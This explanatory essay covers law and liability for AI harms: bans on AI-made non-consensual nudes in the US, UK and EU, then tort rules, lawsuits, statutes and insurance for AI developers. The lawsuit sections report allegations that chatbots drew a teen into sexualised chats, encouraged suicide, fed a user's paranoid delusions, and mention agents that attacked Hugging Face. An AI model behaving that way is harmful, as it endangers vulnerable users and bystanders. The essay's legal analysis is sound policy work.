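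The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or made by AI. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The act's duties for platforms took effect a year later. Any service that mainly carries its users' content must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. A person who makes a fake nude and keeps it private commits no offence under the act, and neither does the company whose app made it.

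Britain criminalises all four acts. The Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 made it an offence to create or request an image, and the Online Safety Act had already made it an offence to share one. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, adds an offence of supplying nudification tools. App stores remain a gap because, as ISD notes, they don't have to assess the risk of illegal content as social networks and search engines do. ISD wants the government to extend that duty to them.

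The EU concentrates on the tool. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned supplying AI systems that generate realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The final text, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers suppliers of systems intended to make such material. It also covers suppliers of systems with which users can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes, if the supplier has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and correct reported misuse. A general image generator with good safeguards is legal, but Grok as it was in early January would probably have broken the rule.

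The test also applies to models that people download, though the law takes into account that a developer can't correct a copy on someone else's computer. If users have to retrain a model before it will produce such images, the ban may well not cover its developer. The ban on using AI to make such images applies only to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people engaged in purely personal activity, so a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate is dealt with under national criminal law.

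Suppliers face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and national authorities can order products off the market, according to Euronews (2026). On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google Play, the App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of nudify apps (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Questioning these companies may be more useful than fining the operators, many of whom have no assets in Europe. Attack of the Fanboy relays a warning that many national authorities lack the legal powers to enforce the ban.

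### Free speech and wrongful removal

Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that the Take It Down Act's deadline will lead platforms to remove lawful material. A small platform may not have time to check whether a picture is consensual pornography, news reporting or satire. Removing it is safer, because the act protects platforms that take down lawful material in good faith, but a platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a federal penalty. The act sets no specific penalty for knowingly false requests and gives the person who posted the image no right to appeal. Critics also fear selective enforcement, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself.

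Supporters reply that delay harms victims much more than it harms most speakers. A publisher can restore a picture that a platform wrongly removed, but a victim can't make her classmates forget one that stayed up for a month. The request must also include a signature, contact details and a statement of good faith, which discourages casual abuse. These are strong reasons for a short deadline, but not for the act's lack of an appeal. Congress could let the person who posted an image contest its removal, and punish deliberately false requests, without giving platforms longer than 48 hours.

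The European ban raises fewer problems for speech because it targets systems designed for abuse or lacking safeguards. It exempts cartoonish pictures, images of unidentifiable people, medical uses and images whose subjects have consented. Some critics, however, think it protects victims too little. Attack of the Fanboy quotes the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz, who argues that requiring an identifiable person sets too high a bar for victims. The researcher Silvia Semenzin wants the maker to prove consent, so that a victim doesn't have to prove its absence. The law partly meets this demand, since its explanatory text says that suppliers of systems intended for sexual images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the subject's consent.

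### What control can still achieve

No government can now stop a determined person from making these images. ISD describes forums where people exchange advice on running free tools on their own computers, with no app store, payment or host involved. Controls can still make a difference because many users are not determined. Someone who taps an ad for a free app may not be willing to install and learn more complicated software, and the large number of free users suggests that much of the traffic comes from casual curiosity. Removing the easy ways to get these tools should therefore prevent some images, although no study has measured how many people blocked from one tool move to another.

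A person who can't use the software can also ask someone who can. On one 4chan board, 43 per cent of the posts that ISD collected were requests for fake nudes. Cui and colleagues found that a small group of producers sustains this activity and teaches newcomers. The most prolific producer was responsible for 780 of the images, or about 3 per cent. Arresting a few such people might have a disproportionately large effect. Britain also criminalises requesting an image, whereas American and EU law mostly do not cover the customer.

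Lost revenue matters even if some sites survive. Paying customers fund the free trials, advertisements and commissions that bring in new users, so an operator that can accept only cryptocurrency will probably have less to spend on all of them. Payment companies can cut off an operator without proving a crime in court, so they can also cut off lawful adult businesses with little explanation. A government that relies on payment companies should want a way for wrongly excluded businesses to object.

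Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says in *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* that removing content after the harm is far from sufficient. She is right that a 48-hour deadline starts too late for many victims, because it begins only after they have found the image and reported it, and they may have to report it to several platforms. But a fake nude does more damage the longer it circulates, so removing it quickly still prevents some harm, while acting afterwards would hardly help with a pathogen or a completed cyberattack.

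Criminal penalties may also deter more people here than they would for chips or open-weight models. When the victim is a classmate, colleague or former partner, the person who made the image often lives in the same country and has a job or a school place to lose. The victim may already suspect who made it, in which case police can start with a suspect instead of an anonymous download, if making or sharing the image is a crime in that country.

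## Lawsuits and liability rules for AI developers

A woman who knows who made a fake nude of her can go to the police and also sue that person for damages. Families who believe a chatbot contributed to a death are now suing its developer.

### Three standards of responsibility

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described reasonable care with a formula. In a slightly expanded form, it requires a company to take a precaution if

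*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the loss if an accident happens, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of the accident without and with the precaution. A $1 million filter that cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent prevents $5 million of expected harm. A company that skips it could owe the whole $500 million, so the filter is a bargain.

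Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. It still has a reason to buy the filter, but also to look for precautions that no court would think of, or to drop an activity whose harms cost more than the activity earns. American courts apply this standard to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

Product liability covers harm from defects in how a company made a product, how it designed it, or what it failed to warn buyers about. Lawyers call this strict liability because the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, though they must still prove the defect. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The second test often depends on whether a safer design was feasible, which brings it close to negligence.

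Product liability rules generally apply to products but not to services or ideas, so developers often deny that a chatbot is a product. The classification matters because these rules are well developed and some lawyers consider them "highly punitive", according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

### What a claimant must prove when someone misuses a model

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write an attack on a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family would first have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. People usually have no duty to control what others do, but in *Tarasoff* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. A developer that reads a user's plans may be in a similar position, though it has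 far more users than a therapist has patients.

The family would next need to identify a careless act or a defect, such as a missing filter that competitors use. Then they would have to show that the attack would probably have failed without the model. This may be the hardest step. If a model multiplies attackers' chance of success by *k*, the share of successful attacks that would have failed without it is

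1 − 1/*k*.

A civil claimant usually has to show that the attack would more likely than not have failed without the model. Without other evidence, the model would have to have more than doubled the attacker's chance of success (*k* above 2). The 2025 laboratory trial with novices estimated that models multiplied success at a typical biology task by 1.4, which implies only a 29 per cent probability that a given success depended on the model. Evidence about the individual case can overcome a weak average. For example, a chat log could show that the attacker was stuck for weeks until the model solved the problem.

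Finally, the developer will argue that the criminal's choice broke the chain of causation. Courts often accept this argument if the crime was unforeseeable. AI developers will find it difficult to claim that a crime was unforeseeable, since they publish reports on how criminals might misuse their models. Congress has also not given them the protection it gave gun makers against most lawsuits over other people's crimes.

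### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide that February. She alleged that one of the company's chatbots had drawn him into sexualised conversations and prompted him to kill himself, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them.

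The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, though the company could still rely on its users' right to receive speech. According to Futurism, she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the product liability claims proceed.

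For product liability, the judge treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where the complaint concerned ideas that its characters expressed. A claim that a model lacked a filter fits the design category fairly well, while a claim that it gave a criminal accurate information looks more like a complaint about ideas.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, criticises the judge for analysing the constitutional question only briefly and notes that courts had dismissed similar suits against other media for decades. No higher court will resolve the disagreement in this case, because the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026 and Conway dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit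 linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or caused the death.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the chatbot had isolated him from his family (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him specific instructions, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). The parents claim both negligence and defective design. For the design claim, they argue that ChatGPT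 was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, according to the Minnesota law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, because its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. The terms-of-use argument seems weak when the user is a child in distress, whose behaviour a developer can easily foresee. The causation argument is more serious, and testing it requires the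 full conversations.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated the case with 11 others against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August, in the latest reported step, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the claimants' side (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). A year after the first complaint, the families were still far from a trial.

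The suit appears to have changed OpenAI's conduct anyway. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company responded by stopping ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. As with Grok, bad publicity may have mattered as much as the legal threat.

### From self-harm to deliberate misuse

In both cases the victim was the user, and the claim is that the chatbot made a vulnerable child's condition worse. Someone who asks a model for help with an attack already intends harm, so the claimants have to blame the developer for assisting a crime someone else chose to commit. On the other hand, the victims of an attack are bystanders who never accepted the developer's terms and did nothing to contribute to their injuries.

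The killing of Suzanne Adams falls between the two kinds of case. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his paranoid delusions about her. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. In April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let the federal suit continue alongside the state one. He wrote that whether the chatbot caused Adams's death and whether it caused Soelberg's suicide were not necessarily the same question, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He was deciding whether the suits overlapped, so he did not answer either question.

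Suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are closer to ordinary criminal misuse. OpenAI argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their complaints, and on 25 November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Developers would learn much more about liability for misuse from a ruling on these motions than they did from *Garcia*.

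The suits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia rely on what OpenAI knew beforehand. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. Eight months later she killed eight people and then herself. The complaints allege that OpenAI's safety reviewers recommended warning the police and that their superiors overruled them to protect the company's image (NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). OpenAI denies that public relations influenced the decision, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the company not alerting the police.

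Seven families sued OpenAI in California in April over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and another 30 people who had been at the school sued in September. OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss the original seven cases, arguing that a court in British Columbia should hear them instead. The province has also sued in California and wants OpenAI to pay for a new school (Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

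A duty that arises when a developer knows of a threat resembles the *Tarasoff* duty and makes the crime much easier to call foreseeable. It could also discourage monitoring, because a developer that never looks at its users' conversations would not learn of threats in them. Legislators could remove this incentive by requiring hosted services to look for credible threats. Such duties would not help when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

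State attorneys general can avoid some of these problems by suing over misleading claims, because they generally don't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it falsely told the public its products were safe. The suits also cite OpenAI's admissions about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Iowa has added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. Because this approach punishes a company for what it said, a developer could reduce its legal risk by promising less without making its model any safer.

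### Liability statutes and bills

Judges are applying old rules to these cases because legislatures have passed few new ones. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, including weapons attacks that cause mass deaths and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage. The final text let the attorney general sue but gave victims no new right to sue. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so courts would have faced the same question about causation as in an ordinary lawsuit.

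The bill would also have kept the original developer responsible for versions of a covered model that others fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Someone modifying a model would have become responsible as a developer only by using more operations than that and spending more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

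Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. An earlier version would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption in their favour in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, but the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not. The law requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, known as independent verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire one, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make them liable. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

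This version is better for victims than the earlier one, under which a developer could have passed an audit and then ignored a new danger. But it gives developers only a modest reason to pay for an audit, and they may worry that a critical report will help plaintiffs in court. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has stopped defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, which matters more as developers release agents.

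The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, and the company then has to rebut it.

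The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so a patient injured in a cyberattack on a hospital could use it, but the hospital could not recover its own losses. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, though the victim still has to show that the product was defective.

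Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a commercial product, the company, not the original developer, is liable for defects in the software. A university that publishes a model without charge would usually qualify for the exemption. A company that gives away a model as part of its business may not, and courts will probably have to decide how closely the release must be connected to the business for the exemption to be lost.

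A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for fault rather than for a defective product. It would have required courts to presume, in some cases, that a defendant's breach of duty had caused what an AI system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October. A business that loses money because of a careless AI developer therefore still depends on national law, which varies between countries.

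Proposals in the US Congress differ on whether to increase or reduce developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and governments sue over them in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from suits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI, if the developers publish certain information about their models. The FRONTIER Act focuses on reports and audits. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 a group of business leaders called for AI liability rules in a roadmap for the new Congress.

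| Measure | Who could sue | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Attorney general | Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophes | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody new | Makes a voluntary audit relevant evidence | Signed in 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured individuals | Strict liability for defective software | National law due by 9 December 2026 |
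| EU AI Liability Directive | People harmed by someone's fault | Easier proof of causation | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals and governments | Product liability for AI systems | Bill |
| RISE Act | Nobody new | Protection from some suits in return for disclosure | Bill |

### When the defendant cannot pay

None of these rules deters a company from causing more harm than it can pay for. Suppose that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. A $20 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent and the expected harm to $20 million. Hand's formula clearly requires the precaution, because it costs $20 million and reduces the expected harm by $80 million.

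But a company with $200 million in assets can lose only $200 million. The precaution reduces its own expected loss from $2 million to $400,000, a saving of $1.6 million. Unless something other than liability persuades it, the company will skip the precaution. More generally, it will pay for a precaution only if

*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *q* × min(*L*, *A*),

where *A* is the company's assets and *q* is the chance that the victims find it and win in court. Even if the victims are certain to win, the company needs $2.5 billion in assets before this precaution is worth taking. If they would win only one case in four, a company that could pay the full $10 billion would merely break even. Difficulties in proving causation can therefore weaken deterrence as much as poverty does.

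The largest developers could survive a $10 billion judgment, but no company could pay $10 trillion for an epidemic that killed a million people, at $10 million a life. A rich parent company may also be able to limit its liability by putting a risky project in a poorly funded subsidiary, because courts seldom make shareholders pay a company's debts.

### Compulsory insurance and the exclusions

A government could require developers to insure against harms they could not afford to pay for. Before the insurer's overheads and profit, cover for the full $10 billion would cost $100 million without the precaution and $20 million with it. The company would save $80 million in premiums by spending $20 million on the precaution. This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk and check whether the company took the precaution. If the premium were the same with or without the precaution, insurance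 would remove even the weak incentive the company had to take it.

The amount of insurance required also matters. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of cover for each site. Requiring the same amount of the AI company would raise its saving from $1.6 million to only $5.6 million. Nuclear operators must also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each a reason to monitor the others. But only a handful of frontier AI developers would share the bill, compared with nearly a hundred reactors.

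Many insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Insurers can usually bear one customer's large loss, but they are more afraid of a flaw in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once.

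Even a leading developer seems to have limited cover. The same newspaper had reported a month earlier that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources thought the real figure was much lower. Specialist insurers have begun to sell AI policies, and the market may grow as they collect data on claims, but there is hardly any data on catastrophes. If a government made $10 billion of cover compulsory now, it might in effect ban the activity or end up providing the insurance itself.

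### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, suggests another way to give companies a reason to prevent harms they could never pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk while it still exists and the victims are alive to sue. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement.

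In the example, the company can pay $200 million of the $10 billion, so $9.8 billion is uncollectable. At a 1 per cent chance, the expected uncollectable harm is $98 million. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a warning accident that does $10 million of damage, and the precaution cuts this chance to 2 per cent. Courts would have to add about $980 million to the damages for each warning accident to make the company account for the whole uncollectable risk.

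The company can't pay $980 million either, so in a warning accident it would lose its entire $200 million instead of $10 million. This raises the value of the precaution to $17.6 million, which is 11 times the original incentive but still just below the precaution's $20 million cost. A company with about $230 million in assets would take the precaution, so Weil's proposal works for much smaller companies than ordinary damages do.

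American constitutional law is a larger obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensatory damages will rarely be acceptable, and here the ratio would be 98 to one. With a limit of nine to one, the precaution would be worth only $9.6 million to the company. California also forbids insurers to pay punitive damages, so the proposal could not easily be combined with compulsory insurance there.

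| Rule | What the company saves by taking the $20 million precaution |
|---|---|
| Ordinary damages for the catastrophe | $1.6 million |
| Compulsory cover of $500 million | $5.6 million |
| Punitive damages limited to nine times the compensation | $9.6 million |
| Punitive damages without a limit | $17.6 million |
| Compulsory cover of $10 billion | $80 million |

The results depend on the assumption that warning accidents are ten times as likely as the catastrophe. If they were 20 times as likely, unlimited punitive damages would be enough. A company might also have no warning accident before a model helps someone start an epidemic. Weil's proposal therefore suits risks that cause small failures first, as the risks from unreliable agents often do. Weil would combine it with compulsory insurance and with strict liability for developing the most dangerous models.

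### Smaller and less traceable defendants

As a capability becomes easier to obtain, victims usually have a poorer defendant to sue. When only hosted models have the capability, victims can sue a large developer that has money, lawyers and records of what its users did. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked and to hand over his chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Nobody could comply with such an order if the man ran the model on his own laptop.

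Once a dangerous capability is available in an open-weight model, a small company can remove the safeguards and sell the result. The EU's Product Liability Directive would probably treat that company as the manufacturer, because a modifier takes on the manufacturer's liability if its change makes the product more dangerous in a way the original maker did not foresee. This test is better than the one in the EU's AI Act guidelines, which might not cover a change that needs so little computing. But the company may have assets worth no more than a few computers, and it can close as soon as somebody sues.

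Eventually an individual can download the altered weights without paying anyone. If victims had a 5 per cent chance of identifying and successfully suing a person with $50,000, that person's expected payment would be $2,500, however many people the attack hurt. Damages will not deter such a person, though prison may. Gomes therefore concludes that liability gives commercial actors an incentive but does not address non-commercial misuse. San Francisco's suits against nudify sites faced a milder version of this problem, because new sites appeared as others closed.

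### Liability for publishing weights

A law could make a model's original publisher pay for harm that others cause with the model, since the publisher is often the only party left with money. The argument for this is that a publisher can foresee that people will remove the safeguards, and the prospect of paying would encourage it to test the model properly before release. A publisher that expected to pay $100 million for a dangerous release would probably keep the model on its own servers.

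Like a domestic release test, the rule would miss Moonshot and Z.ai, because victims would struggle to collect a judgment in China. Causation would also again be hard to prove, since a publisher could often show that the attacker might have used an equally good model instead.

Liability could hurt open research more than large companies. Suppose a university publishes a model that brings the public $50 million in benefits and causes $1 million in expected harm. Publishing it is worthwhile for society, but if the university earns nothing from the release and must pay for all the harm, it has a financial reason to withhold the model. Unlike a company that sells a hosted service, it cannot raise prices to cover the cost, because the download is free. Even a weak lawsuit can ruin a researcher who has to pay a lawyer, and insurers' exclusions make fear of such lawsuits more reasonable.

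Eric Goldman, a law professor sceptical of suits like *Garcia*, writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that claimants' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", or their early victories could come to nothing. The first outcome looks unlikely for companies that can settle several cases and carry on, but more plausible for volunteers and small laboratories.

The European exemption for non-commercial software protects these groups, but an attacker can misuse a free model from a charity as easily as one from a company. An exemption based on how dangerous the model is would fit the problem better. A publisher could be exempt from liability for crimes other people commit with its model if the model had passed an independent test with its safeguards removed. Ordinary researchers would rarely have to worry, as long as the tests were cheap for small models. A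 publisher that released a dangerous model without testing it, or after the model failed the test, would have to pay for the foreseeable harm, up to the limit of its assets.
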